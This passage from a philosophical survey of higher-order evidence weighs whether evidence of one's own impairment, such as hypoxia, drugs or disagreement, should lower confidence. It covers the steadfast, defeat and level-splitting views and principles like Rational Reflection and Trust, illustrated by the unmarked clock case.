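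Weatherson rejects the idea that such evidence must affect the original belief. Russell (2020), reviewing Weatherson's book *Normative Externalism*, describes his example. Danail, whom Milica has good reason to trust, tells her that he saw a mutual friend at the mall. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very unreliable at processing testimony. Weatherson thinks she should stay just as confident, because the drug is not evidence that the friend was somewhere else and gives her no reason to think Danail is unreliable. Russell accepts both points but thinks she should become less confident anyway, because she has reason to distrust how her mind processes Danail's testimony, even if the testimony itself is good. This explains how the drug could matter without being evidence about Danail or the mall, but it assumes that distrust of a mental process should extend to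 the beliefs it produces. Russell would need a separate argument to convince someone who denies that.

### Does reckless action show that the belief is too strong?

Cases about action appear to provide such support. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, Aisha would be reckless to head out over the Pacific after noticing her altitude, which surely shows that she shouldn't be very confident that she has enough fuel. The argument assumes that a belief is too strong if it would be wrong to act on it.

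Having reason to check a belief doesn't always mean having reason to doubt it. A surgeon may know which kidney she has to remove, but she should still look at the patient's records before she operates, because the check takes a moment and a mistake would be irreversible. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues that knowing something is not always enough to make it appropriate to act on it. Two people may both know that a film starts at seven, one from the listings and the other from the listings and a call to the cinema. The second is in a stronger position, and Brown thinks that some situations call for the stronger position. On this view, the doctor who drank the coffee may have to get a second opinion because the patient's life is at stake, and this needn't mean that she should doubt the dose.

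But the stakes alone can't explain what changes when the doctor hears about the coffee. Suppose she could properly have prescribed the dose on her own authority just before the news, but can't five minutes later. The patient is no sicker and the medicine is no more dangerous. A fall in the confidence she ought to have would explain the difference. But those who deny that her confidence should fall can say instead that she should now doubt that her evidence supports the dose, even though she should remain confident of it, and that nobody should risk a patient's life on a belief they have such doubts about. The prescribing case therefore doesn't settle whether her confidence should fall.

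The bet is harder to explain this way. It involves no patient or professional duty, and its terms already set how much you would lose if you were wrong. Anyone 99% confident of the answer should expect to make money by accepting. So people who think you should stay that confident have to say either that you should take the bet or that you may turn down a bet you rationally expect to win.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, offers a way to resist the argument while respecting the reaction behind it. She agrees that people who keep their beliefs in such cases are unreasonable and open to criticism, because they show dispositions that are bad for acquiring knowledge or true beliefs. But she thinks the belief can still be rational. Taking the $90 bet is a terrible policy for people who can't tell whether they are immune. If all hundred subjects took it,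 the 20 immune ones would win $200 between them and the other 80 would lose about $7,200. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, you could deserve criticism for following such a policy even though your belief about Ferdinand is rational.

Her distinction also weakens one of Christensen's explanations of why people should take evidence of their own error seriously. He points out that people who get such a warning often have made a mistake, and the warning helps them deal with it, as when a tired medical resident rechecks a diagnosis or a judge withdraws from a case she is emotionally invested in. This is a good reason to be the kind of person who heeds such warnings. Lasonen-Aarnio can accept it and still deny that ignoring a warning makes a person's belief irrational when she made no mistake.

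She draws the distinction mainly because she thinks no consistent set of rules could let evidence of error defeat every belief it targets. But the distinction leaves her with an awkward verdict about the bet. If you are rational to be 99% confident that Ferdinand is not a bull, you are also rational to expect a profit, yet you would be unreasonable to act on that expectation.

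## Can higher-order evidence count for nothing?

Some philosophers think Aisha should stay confident about her fuel, though they know how reckless this makes her look. They argue that her readings still support her conclusion, and that attempts to explain how her altitude could change what she should believe have problems too.

### Evidence that entails its conclusion

Suppose that Aisha's readings guarantee that she has enough fuel, instead of making it 99% likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument about this version of the case:

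1. Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel.
2. After she notices her altitude, her total evidence still entails it.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So rationality still requires her to believe that she has enough fuel.
5. After she notices her altitude, rationality requires her to suspend judgment about the fuel.
6. So rationality requires her to violate one of its own requirements.

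Someone who holds the steadfast view avoids this conclusion by denying step 5. On this view, Aisha should keep believing what her evidence entails, so no conflict arises.

If the readings entail the conclusion, one cannot reply that the readings and the altitude together support a credence of only 0.5, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows whatever information is added to them.

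Defenders of the defeat view can instead question step 3, which needs a limit because nobody believes all the consequences of their evidence, and some are too obscure for anyone to notice. Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, suggests one could restrict such requirements to consequences that are obvious or accessible enough to the thinker. Within that limit, he finds it plausible that you should be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it. For example, it would be very odd to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it.

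Relaxing the requirement has side effects. Titelbaum describes a mathematical model of belief in which someone can be less than certain that if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is. In that model, the person can also be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is, and learning that Socrates is mortal may no longer support the generalization.

The entailment argument therefore shows a real drawback of the defeat view, though Christensen already acknowledges it. Whether the drawback is serious enough to reject the view depends on how bad the alternatives are.

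### Kelly's two views

Thomas Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) reaches a steadfast conclusion about disagreement. Suppose Greg and Ben, two characters from Titelbaum, are equally good at arithmetic and work on the same problem. Greg gets the right answer and Ben makes a slip. When they compare answers, each has the original evidence plus the facts that Greg drew one conclusion from it and Ben drew another. Kelly argued that the opinions of two equally good judges cancel out, which leaves the original evidence to settle the matter. On this view, called the right-reasons view, Greg should keep his answer and Ben should switch to it.

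Aisha has no opposing opinion or other higher-order evidence to cancel out the evidence of her altitude. To reach the same verdict about her, one has to argue that her altitude was never relevant to what she should think about the fuel.

Kelly himself moved to a more moderate position. In 2010, as Titelbaum reports, he argued against the right-reasons view by imagining more people on Ben's side. If a thousand people who were far better at arithmetic than Greg all got Ben's answer, Greg surely ought to reconsider. Disagreement with one equal differs from this only in degree, so Ben's answer should lower Greg's confidence a little too.

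On Kelly's later "total evidence" view, what you should believe depends on your first-order and higher-order evidence together. Greg and Ben needn't meet halfway, because the original evidence still favours Greg's answer. The view suggests that Aisha's credence should fall below 0.99 but still depend partly on her readings. It gives no formula for how far her credence should fall.

Kelly still objects to bracketing the first-order evidence entirely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks this would make rationality too easy to achieve, because someone could botch the original reasoning completely, adjust to the higher-order evidence, and end up with a credence as rational as that of someone who had reasoned well. Christensen replies that a person who got every step right is still more rational than one who got only the last step right. Even if so, it is hard to see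 what is wrong with the careless person's present credence if both people should now ignore the original evidence.

### Can a mistake about rationality be rational?

Titelbaum defends the right-reasons view from a premise that many of its opponents accept, which is that epistemic akrasia is irrational. His main argument, applied to a belief about fuel, goes like this:

1. It is never rational to hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids you to hold it.
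2. Suppose that your situation requires you to believe that you have enough fuel, but also permits you to believe that rationality forbids this.
3. Then you could have a rationally flawless set of beliefs that includes "rationality forbids me to believe that I have enough fuel".
4. If that set doesn't include the belief that you have enough fuel, it omits something your situation requires, so it isn't flawless.
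5. If the set does include the belief that you have enough fuel, it is akratic, so by step 1 it isn't flawless.
6. So no situation can be as step 2 supposes.

The conclusion is surprising because people can usually have good evidence for false beliefs, as the detective with the planted fingerprints does. If Titelbaum is right, misleading evidence can't make it rational to think that rationality forbids a belief it in fact requires.

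He extends the result to what he calls the fixed point thesis: "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." The thesis covers only truths that can be known a priori, without relying on experience, so if you misremember your evidence, you may be wrong about what you should believe without being irrational. It also forbids only false beliefs, so people who have never thought about rationality don't violate it.

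To extend the result from your own situation to others, Titelbaum needs to explain why misleading evidence can't support mistakes about what rationality requires. He thinks the most obvious explanation is that everyone has a priori justification for the truth about these requirements, which no empirical evidence can outweigh. You can work out what a body of evidence supports by reflecting on it, and this works just as well for someone else's evidence or the evidence you had yesterday.

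The ban on akrasia doesn't by itself support the steadfast view. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat and the Impossibility of Self-Misleading Evidence*, uses similar premises to defend higher-order defeat. In one of his examples, John, an experienced driver with a good record, believes he drives better than average, then reads that drivers, especially men, tend to overestimate their skill. If akrasia is irrational and beliefs should fit the total evidence, John's total evidence can't decisively support his belief while also supporting the claim that it doesn't support that belief. But these premises don't settle whether John should dismiss what he read or become less confident in his belief.

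Titelbaum argues for dismissing such news because heeding it would lead a person to misjudge what their earlier evidence supported. Suppose that a thousand expert mathematicians tell Greg that he made a mistake. If he defers to them, he will come to believe both that his answer is wrong and that his original evidence never supported it. The second belief is mistaken about what rationality required of him before he met them, so the fixed point thesis forbids it. Titelbaum concludes that Greg shouldn't defer to the experts, and that he also shouldn't suspend judgment when a few experts or a single equal disagree with him.

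This last step is easier to resist in Aisha's case. The fixed point thesis forbids her to believe falsely that her readings didn't support her conclusion, but it doesn't forbid her to be unsure whether they did. Titelbaum extends the ban to suspending judgment by arguing that if some number of experts could make Greg suspend judgment, a larger number could make him believe the opposite. But stronger evidence of hypoxia would only make Aisha more certain that her calculation was worthless, and a worthless calculation isn't evidence that the tank is low. The argument applies more directly to Christensen's drugged coffee case, since people susceptible to that drug almost always get the answer wrong.

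### Field's objection

In *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, Claire Field (2017) doubts that everyone has a priori justification that no evidence can outweigh. If the claim that everyone has it is about actual people, establishing it would require looking at their situations. If the claim is about the nature of rational requirements, it needs an explanation, because most recent defenders of a priori justification think other evidence can defeat such justification. The obviousness of rational requirements may not explain this, since Titelbaum thinks they depend on a person's situation, which would make them less obvious than basic logical principles. Philosophers also disagree about many of them, including whether to become less confident when an equal disagrees with you.

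Clayton Littlejohn defends the fixed point thesis without claiming that everyone has this justification. He thinks rationality is competence in handling reasons, and that a false belief about what rationality requires shows a lack of that competence. Field replies that skilled people often have false beliefs about what their skill requires, so someone might reason well while holding a bad theory of reasoning.

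Field also points out that Titelbaum's argument can be run in reverse. If the ban on akrasia implies that nobody can be rationally mistaken about rationality, and this implication seems incredible, we could give up the ban, as defenders of the level-splitting view do. So someone can accept that the argument is valid without accepting the steadfast view.

### Smithies on ideal thinkers

Declan Smithies accepts the ban on akrasia and defends an even more demanding ideal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an ideally rational thinker always knows what rationality requires and which of its requirements apply to her. She is therefore never misled about what her evidence supports.

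Smithies's view conflicts with Christensen's claim that even a perfect reasoner should take evidence of her own error seriously. For Smithies, if she became unsure whether her proof worked, she would already have fallen short of the ideal. He can say that she doesn't have to prove she is perfect, because she knows what her evidence supports without first establishing that she is reliable.

Smithies doesn't expect ordinary people to meet this standard. He accepts that someone like Aisha may be wrong about what her evidence is or what it supports, but he counts such mistakes as departures from ideal rationality. He adds a separate account of non-ideal rationality, on which people with limited abilities can reasonably lower their confidence. This makes his view much easier to accept, but it also means that Aisha can't use his claim about ideal thinkers to decide what to do.

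### Is it evidence at all?

In *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?* (2021), Eyal Tal argues that learning that one of your beliefs may be irrational can't justify changing it. If the belief was rational, the information is misleading. If it was irrational, the evidence you already had required you to change it, so the information is superfluous. Tal thinks you can rule the information out as a reason for changing your belief because you know in advance that it is either misleading or superfluous, even though you don't know which.

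A natural objection is that someone who has made a mistake may never discover it without a warning. Tal can agree that warnings are useful. He claims that the original evidence already gave the person all the justification she needed to change her mind, and that the warning adds nothing to that justification.

Tal's argument is less convincing for evidence of unreliability that isn't evidence of irrationality. For Ye's doctor, whose drug made her miss symptoms, the news seems neither misleading nor superfluous, because her diagnosis may well be wrong and her original evidence didn't require her to change it. The argument therefore works best when the thinker had all the relevant evidence and the only question is how she assessed it.

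The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related observation by Sophie Horowitz and Schoenfield. If higher-order evidence should affect our beliefs about the world, it will predictably tend to make ideally rational thinkers less accurate. They were already responding correctly to their first-order evidence, so doubts about their reasoning can only move them away from what that evidence supports. But someone who has just learned that she may be hypoxic can't assume that she is ideally rational.

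### What could it be a reason for?

Whiting's *Whither Higher-Order Evidence?* (2019) considers how higher-order evidence might affect, in its own right, what it is rational to believe. If it does, it should presumably either be a reason for or against believing something or change the strength of other reasons.

By one of his tests, something is a reason for you to do a thing only if you could do it for that reason. You can fear a dog because it is rabid, but you can't stop fearing it on the grounds that fear would make your hands shake, even if you would be safer with steady hands. So the shaking doesn't seem to be a reason against fear in the sense that the rabies is a reason for it. Likewise, the fact that Aisha's belief may be irrational might make it a bad belief to have without being a reason for which she could give it up.

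Perhaps Aisha's altitude is instead a reason not to base her belief on her readings. Whiting compares this to offering Layla £100 to raise her arm for a non-financial reason. Layla could raise her arm for the money, but she can't make the money her reason for raising it for some other reason. He thinks Aisha likewise couldn't make her high altitude her reason for basing her belief on something other than her readings.

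Whiting finds a distinctive role for higher-order evidence only as a reason to want or do something. Aisha's altitude could be a reason to descend or to ask someone on the ground to check her figures. He tentatively concludes that it makes no distinctive difference to what she should believe, but recognizes that one could instead conclude that the theory of reasons is incomplete. Anyone who finds Christensen's examples compelling will prefer the second conclusion, since those examples are at least as persuasive as a general theory about what counts as a reason.

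### Rules that no evidence can defeat

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that defenders of the defeat view have trouble specifying which rules a rational person follows. Suppose you follow the rule "believe what you seem to see, unless you have reason to think appearances are a poor guide here". It looks to you as if it is snowing, so you believe it is. You then get strong but misleading evidence that a drug is making you misjudge how things look to you. This isn't evidence that appearances are a poor guide, and it still looks to you as if it is snowing, so the rule still requires you to believe it is. The defeat view, however, requires you to suspend judgment. If both requirements come from correct rules, those rules conflict.

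One way to avoid the conflict is to add an exception to the rule, so that you follow it unless you have evidence that you are misapplying it. But you could also get evidence that the amended rule is wrong or that you are misapplying it. Adding another exception would raise the same problem.

Another option is to rank the rules, so that a rule about responding to higher-order evidence takes priority over a rule about perception. That requires a further rule for deciding which takes priority. But you could also get evidence that this ranking rule is mistaken, or that you are bad at applying it. Either no evidence can defeat the ranking rule, or you need another rule above it, and so on forever. Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that finite beings could be guided by an infinite hierarchy of rules.

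The remaining option is what Lasonen-Aarnio calls an "Über-rule", a single rule that specifies the right response to every possible situation, taking all higher-order evidence into account. Suppose a chart lists all the rule's instructions, and an oracle who is an expert on rationality tells you that the instruction for your present situation is wrong. If you should now distrust that instruction, the rule fails in a situation it was meant to cover. One could design the rule to avoid such failures, perhaps by having it give no instruction in some situations. Lasonen-Aarnio grants that such a rule may be possible but doubts that anyone could state it in a finite, informative way or use it as a guide. Such a rule would also imply that the ordinary rules people reason by were never correct.

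Accepting the conflict as a real dilemma doesn't help much either. Defenders of the defeat view usually think suspending judgment is the best thing for Aisha to do, even if it violates some rule. To explain why, they need to say which violation is worse, which brings back the problem of ranking the rules.

Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when you have strong evidence that it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that anyone who thinks some final rule is immune to defeat needs to explain why the rules that originally required Aisha to trust her calculation aren't immune too.

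Her argument is strongest against the claim that evidence of error can defeat any belief. Someone could hold that evidence of hypoxia defeats Aisha's belief while denying that an oracle could defeat every rule of reasoning at once. This more limited view still needs a principled account of which beliefs such evidence can defeat. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, calls her reasoning powerful but thinks some theories of higher-order defeat escape the main argument.

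Darren Bradley replies in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?* (2019) by defending the Über-rule. He agrees that it would be unwieldy and perhaps infinitely long, and accepts that no simple rules connect a person's circumstances with what she should believe. But he denies that the rule has to be immune to defeat. Although it applies to everyone, a person can get misleading evidence against it and rationally become less confident that it is correct.

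Bradley replies that being subject to a rule is different from being confident in it. This makes the oracle less threatening, because you can doubt a rule and still be subject to it. The reply does less to answer the worry about guidance. Perhaps people can reason rationally without being able to state the Über-rule, just as they can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. But Aisha wants to know what to do about her altitude, and she can't work that out from a rule that nobody can state.

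### What if the defeat principle is itself in doubt?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sam, who believes that higher-order evidence can defeat beliefs. If he learns that many equally capable philosophers disagree, then by his own view he should become less confident in that view.

He could then face inconsistent requirements. If he also has evidence that he has misjudged some other question, the principle requires him to become less confident about that question. But it also requires him to doubt the principle itself, which seems to require him to lower that confidence less, or not at all. He might even keep changing his mind about the principle. Once he gives it up, he no longer accepts his reason for giving it up, so he returns to it, and the disagreement then leads him to abandon it again.

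Titelbaum notes that this happened to Elga, who found that many of his peers rejected his view that people should give ground to their peers. Elga responded that the principle doesn't apply to itself. His analogy is a consumer magazine that rates both toasters and other consumer magazines. If it recommends one toaster but also tells readers to follow a rival magazine that recommends another, nobody can follow all its advice. To be consistent, it has to recommend itself over its rivals. Elga thinks the same is true of a person's most basic methods of forming beliefs, and that the exception is therefore not arbitrary.

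Titelbaum argues that exempting each principle from itself isn't enough, because principles can undermine one another. Suppose you should believe reliable testimony unless it contradicts this rule. A reliable person tells you that either you have no hands or nobody should believe testimony. That doesn't contradict the rule, because both could be true if you had no hands. But you can see that you have hands, so it follows that nobody should believe testimony. Perception, testimony and logic have together led you to the conclusion the exception was supposed to prevent.

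Titelbaum would block this by exempting every a priori truth about what rationality requires. If "these readings support the conclusion that there is enough fuel" is one of those truths, the exemption protects both the defeat principle and Aisha's view of her readings. Elga would then need to explain why the principle deserves protection but Aisha's calculation doesn't.

Christensen thinks Sam should doubt the defeat principle when he has good reason to, but should keep following it. The circle arises only if people must always form their beliefs in the way they currently think most rational, and the principle doesn't require that. Sam may then end up with beliefs that he has reason to think irrational, so Christensen has to accept that akrasia is sometimes rational. Other philosophers propose that people should hold such principles with an attitude other than belief, which disagreement might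 not threaten in the same way.

The objection shows that someone who accepts the defeat principle must either make an exception for the principle itself or sometimes follow it while doubting it. Even if no reply to the objection is fully satisfying, it doesn't show that the principle is false. People can have misleading evidence against almost any truth, and there is no obvious reason why truths about higher-order evidence should be different.

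### Is the steadfast view dogmatic?

The steadfast view requires many people to change their minds, though it can sound like permission for everyone to ignore evidence of their own mistakes. Imagine 100 pilots at Aisha's altitude, half of whom have misread what their instruments support. The view requires the 50 who calculated correctly to stay 99% confident, and the other 50 to become 99% confident of the opposite of what they now think. If all 100 complied, about 99 would be right about their fuel.

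No pilot can tell which group she is in, so one who calculated badly will think that the view entitles her to keep her conclusion. Titelbaum discusses the same worry about Greg and Ben and says that it rests on a misunderstanding of what the right-reasons view is for. The view concerns what you should do *if* you assessed your evidence correctly, and other principles determine whether you did. He compares it with the rule that if you ought to do something, you ought to take the steps needed to do it. Someone who is wrong about what he ought to do may take the wrong steps, but that is no objection to the rule.

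He also denies that learning of a disagreement prevents someone from reaching the right answer. Before Greg spoke to Ben, he could see that his evidence entailed his answer, and he can still see this after learning what Ben thinks. This is harder to accept when someone learns that they may be hypoxic or drugged, because either condition can leave people feeling just as sure of a wrong answer.

Kelly has argued that dogmatism in cases like this isn't always irrational. The steadfast view can also allow that Aisha should have her figures checked before she flies on. But if she may rely on her calculation, it is hard to see why she can't also use it to conclude that hypoxia hasn't affected her, an inference Christensen finds absurd.

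## Can you keep a belief while doubting that your evidence supports it?

On the level-splitting view, Aisha should base her beliefs about her fuel on her readings, and her beliefs about her own reasoning on her altitude. So she should stay 99% confident that she has enough fuel, while thinking there is only an even chance that her readings support this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Allen Coates, Timothy Williamson, Brian Weatherson, Ralph Wedgwood and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio among the view's defenders. The view's obvious advantage is that it applies each body of evidence to the question it bears on, so Aisha neither sets aside her readings nor dismisses the risk that she is impaired. Its drawback is that it implies epistemic akrasia is sometimes rational.

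### Evidence that misleads about itself

Lasonen-Aarnio argues for accepting this cost with a schematic case, which Christensen describes in *Epistemic Akrasia*, of someone whose evidence favours a false theory about evidence. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is rational to believe what your total evidence supports.
2. You can have misleading evidence about what your evidence supports, as you can about most things. For example, experts may assure you that a certain kind of evidence never supports anything.
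3. Their testimony can be convincing without weakening the evidence you have about the world.
4. So your total evidence can support a claim and also support "my evidence doesn't support this claim".
5. So it can be rational to believe both.

Titelbaum would reject step 2, because he thinks evidence can never make it rational to be mistaken about what is rational. Others can question step 3. Skipper describes Sophie, a logic student who makes several errors in a proof and wrongly concludes that a formula is not a tautology (a formula that is true however its parts are interpreted). Her classmates reach the same conclusion, and her normally competent professor confirms it. If we assessed her two bodies of evidence separately, we would have to say that her total evidence supports believing that her proof works but not believing its conclusion. Skipper calls this reasoning naive. The professor's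 word surely gives Sophie some reason to believe the conclusion too, so we can't work out what her total evidence supports by assessing each part alone.

But Lasonen-Aarnio needs only one case in which the misleading evidence leaves the rest of the evidence intact. Testimony for a false theory of evidence is a good candidate, since it needn't cast doubt on any particular fact about the world. News of hypoxia is a worse one, because it suggests that Aisha reached her conclusion by a process that often leads to false answers. So someone could accept Lasonen-Aarnio's argument and still deny that Aisha should split levels.

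### False records and strange bets

Horowitz (2014), in *Evidence as a guide to truth*, argues that epistemic akrasia is irrational because it licenses bad reasoning and irrational action. Her example is Sam, a detective who knows that his evidence points strongly to one of many suspects in a jewel theft. After a night studying the evidence, he correctly concludes that it points to Lucy. His partner then tells him that his late-night reasoning was sloppy nine of the last ten times, and that he is almost always wrong about what the evidence supports.

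If Sam splits levels, he will think that Lucy is the thief and that his evidence probably doesn't support this. He then can't credit the evidence with leading him to the thief, so he has to conclude that he got lucky. He could also use Lucy's guilt to argue that his partner's warning was misleading on this occasion.

The problem gets worse with repetition. Suppose Aisha does ten such calculations on different flights, gets each one right, and stays 99% confident of every answer despite her altitude. If the answers are independent, she should be about 90% confident that all ten were right (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A pilot with a 50% chance on each calculation would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tries. Aisha could therefore conclude that hypoxia never affected her, without ever checking how much fuel was in the tank. She would be in no better position than Christensen's driver, who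 tests her fuel gauge by looking at it twice.

The bets are just as odd. Suppose Sam is 95% confident that Lucy is the thief and 10% confident that his evidence points to her. He should be willing to risk $90 to win $10 on her guilt, since he expects to gain $5 on average. He should also be willing to risk $80 to win $20 on his evidence not pointing to her, since he expects to gain $10. Yet he knows his evidence is good, so he should expect it to point to the thief. Horowitz thinks it plainly irrational to treat the two bets as unrelated. Sam would also have to recommend that the police raid Lucy's apartment, though he could offer them little justification.

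Lasonen-Aarnio replies to such worries by extending her earlier distinction between a rational belief and a reasonable believer. As Christensen explains it, she thinks the thought "it isn't rational for me to believe this" gives a person a conclusive reason to stop believing if it is true. In Sam's case it is false, so his belief about Lucy can still be rational. But people can't reliably tell when such thoughts are false. Someone who ignores this false one would probably also ignore true ones, and so keep many irrational beliefs. On this account, Sam's beliefs fit his evidence, but he holds them because of a bad disposition.

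This explains why Sam seems open to criticism, but it doesn't deal with the false record. If each of Aisha's ten beliefs is rational and she counts them correctly, it is hard to say where her reasoning goes wrong. A level-splitter could say that she mustn't use her conclusions about the fuel as evidence about her own reliability. But that would require her to bracket those conclusions, and one of the view's main attractions was that it avoided bracketing.

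### The unmarked clock

Level-splitters have a stronger case in an example that Williamson devised and Christensen and Elga adapted. In Christensen's version, from *Rational Reflection* (2010), Chloe looks at an unmarked clock with only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. She can see only roughly where the hand points.

To keep the numbers simple, suppose that wherever the hand is, Chloe should have a credence of 0.5 in its true position and 0.25 in each neighbouring position. She knows that her eyesight limits her in this way. The hand is at 21 minutes past the hour, and her credences are as they should be.

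| Possible position | Chloe's credence that the hand is there | Credence in "21" she should have if it is there |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Chloe can use the table to estimate how confident she ought to be that the hand is at 21. Her estimate is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.375. Her actual credence is 0.5, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is too high and no chance that it is too low.

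If you expect your confidence to be off in a particular direction, you should normally correct it. Christensen compares two people who are each 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat. Ava doubts that 70% is exactly right but has no idea whether it is too high or too low, so she can reasonably keep it. Brayden, a staunch Republican, learns that he almost always overestimates the chance of outcomes he dreads and never underestimates it, so he should lower his credence. Chloe seems to be in Brayden's position, but lowering her credence would take her away from what her view of the clock supports, so some mild akrasia looks rational.

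### Three principles

Philosophers have tried to state exactly how a person's credences should fit her opinions about which credences are rational. In the formulas below, Cr stands for her own credences and Pr for the credences that are rational in her situation, whatever they are. The vertical bar means "on the supposition that".

Christensen considers a principle he calls Rational Reflection:

Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n

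In words, on the supposition that the rational credence in a claim is n, your credence in the claim should be n. This principle implies that your credence should equal your best estimate of the rational one, so it would require Chloe's credence to be 0.375. The principle gives the wrong result in the clock case. The rational credence in "21" is 0.5 only if the hand is at 21, so on the supposition that it is 0.5, Chloe should be certain that the hand is there, not 0.5 confident.

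Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, shows that the problem extends beyond clocks. On the supposition that a particular set of credences is the rational one, you should be certain that it is. Rational Reflection requires your credences on that supposition to match the set, so the set must already include certainty about its own rationality. The same goes for every set you think might be rational, so you would have to be certain that rationality requires you to be certain about what is rational.

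Elga rejects that result because of a case about another pilot, Bill. Ground control warns Bill that there is a 99% chance his air will soon be low on oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. The air stays normal, but until someone tells Bill so, he should be unsure whether his credences are rational.

Elga's replacement, New Rational Reflection, concerns a particular set of credences, f:

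Cr(A | f is ideal) = f(A | f is ideal)

"Ideal" means perfectly rational for you in your situation. Elga compares the candidates to a panel of purported experts. If you suppose that Sherlock is the true expert, you should adopt the opinions he would have after learning that he is, rather than his current ones, because he may not know who the true expert is.

Chloe satisfies this principle. If the credences that go with position 21 are ideal, the hand is at 21. Chloe is therefore certain of "21" on the supposition that those credences are ideal, and someone who had them and learned that they were ideal would be certain of it too. If the credences that go with 20 or 22 are ideal instead, both Chloe and someone who had those credences and learned that they were ideal should give "21" a credence of zero. Averaging over the three possibilities, weighted by Chloe's credence in each, gives 0.5 ×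 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5, which is her credence in "21".

Dorst thinks New Rational Reflection permits too much. Imagine a clock with a single hand and twelve positions. A glance should leave you equally confident of the true position and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 2, you should be two-thirds confident that it points to an odd number, because 1 and 3 are two of the three possibilities. But if it is at 1 or 3, you should be only one-third confident that it points to an odd number. So when the hand is at 2, you should be two-thirds confident that it points to an odd number and that you shouldn't be so confident that it does.

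The same thing happens at every position on the clock, so you can be certain in advance that the rational credence about odd and even will favour the wrong answer. If you were offered bets on this and would always take the one that was rational after a glance, you would do better not to look and to decline to bet. New Rational Reflection is consistent with all of this.

Dorst's alternative is Trust. In its simplest form, it requires that:

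Cr(A | Pr(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

If you learn that it is rational to be at least t confident of a claim, you should be at least t confident of it. The full principle applies the same test after you suppose any further information B:

Pr(A | B and Pr(A | B) ≥ t) ≥ t

Trust rules out the odd-number case, since learning that it was rational to be two-thirds confident of an odd number would show you that the number was even. It allows only part of Chloe's case, the mismatch between 0.5 and 0.375, because if she learned that a credence of at least 0.5 in "21" was rational, she would become certain that the hand was at 21.

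But the simplified numbers violate Trust for another claim. They make Chloe certain that the hand is at 20, 21 or 22. If it is at 20 or 22, she should be only 0.75 confident of this, because she should leave open a position one minute further out. So she is certain of something while thinking it 50% likely that she shouldn't be. Trust rules this out, because it also implies that if you learn that the rational credence in a claim is at most t, you should be at most t confident of it.

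The mismatch remains without this sharp cut-off. If the dial has only three positions, each next to the other two, and the credences are still 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, Chloe rules nothing out, so she isn't certain of anything she should doubt. Her credence in the true position is still 0.5 and her estimate of the rational credence is still 0.375, yet her credences fully satisfy Trust. So someone can accept a fairly strict link between the two levels and still allow mild akrasia.

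Skipper, in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, argues that you should always be certain about what you should believe, because uncertainty about it leads to at least a mild form of akrasia. He denies that such certainty would make you insensitive to higher-order evidence. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, argues that ideal thinkers are subject only to random errors, never systematic ones, and that Christensen's and Elga's uses of the clock example ignore this. By contrast, Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, argues that rational uncertainty about what to think is pervasive, and rejects the intuition that first-order and higher-order opinions must "line up".

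### Does the clock help the pilot?

Elga explains why the clock is special by contrasting it with the case of Pangloss, who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed. Pangloss is sure that the rational credence is either 99% or 66%, but he has no idea which. For his overall credence to be 99%, he must be about 99% confident of success even supposing that the rational credence is 66%, and nothing about the talks explains why he should be.

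Chloe has an explanation, because what she should believe depends on where the hand is, and that is what she is trying to find out. If she learned that the rational credence in "21" was only 0.25, she would learn that the hand was not at 21.

Aisha is much more like Pangloss. On the level-splitting view, she thinks her readings are equally likely to support having enough fuel or not having enough. For her overall credence in having enough to be 0.99, she must be at least 98% confident of it even on the supposition that her readings make it 99% likely that she doesn't. At 98%, she would have to be certain of having enough on the opposite supposition. This violates all three principles, and it is hard to imagine what could justify it, since the amount of fuel in her tank doesn't determine whether hypoxia has affected her.

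Irena's case is similar. Whether the former government caused the famine has no bearing on whether her school distorted her judgment. If she learned that the archive clears the government, she would have no reason to stay confident that it was guilty. So the clock case shows that some akrasia can be rational, but that doesn't help someone who wants to keep a belief after learning about a drug or brainwashing.

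### Akrasia after a drug

Christensen nevertheless argues that a drug can make akrasia rational. He credits Horowitz with noticing that whether akrasia is rational depends on whether evidence that a belief is irrational also suggests that it is inaccurate. For most people, such evidence does suggest inaccuracy. Christensen's example is Anya, another sleep-deprived medical resident, who has a history of miscalculating doses when tired. If she stays confident of a dose while thinking her confidence is probably irrational, she is being irrational, even if her patient's chart supports that dose.

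Berto, a philosophy student, has taken part in trials of a drug much like the one in Christensen's coffee example. The drug made him judge valid logical arguments invalid and invalid ones valid. Now he takes pills that he has every reason to think are the same drug, but they are a placebo. He then considers a valid argument, and it looks valid to him. Because he knows what the drug does, he concludes that the argument is probably invalid.

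Berto also accepts a theory of rationality on which people in his position should first assess an argument correctly and then reverse their verdict. He now believes the argument is invalid. If he is right, someone who followed that procedure would conclude that it was valid. So Berto thinks that "valid" is the rational conclusion in his situation and that his own belief is irrational. But he also thinks that, for someone on this drug, the irrational answer is the correct one. Christensen sees no tension in this from Berto's own point of view.

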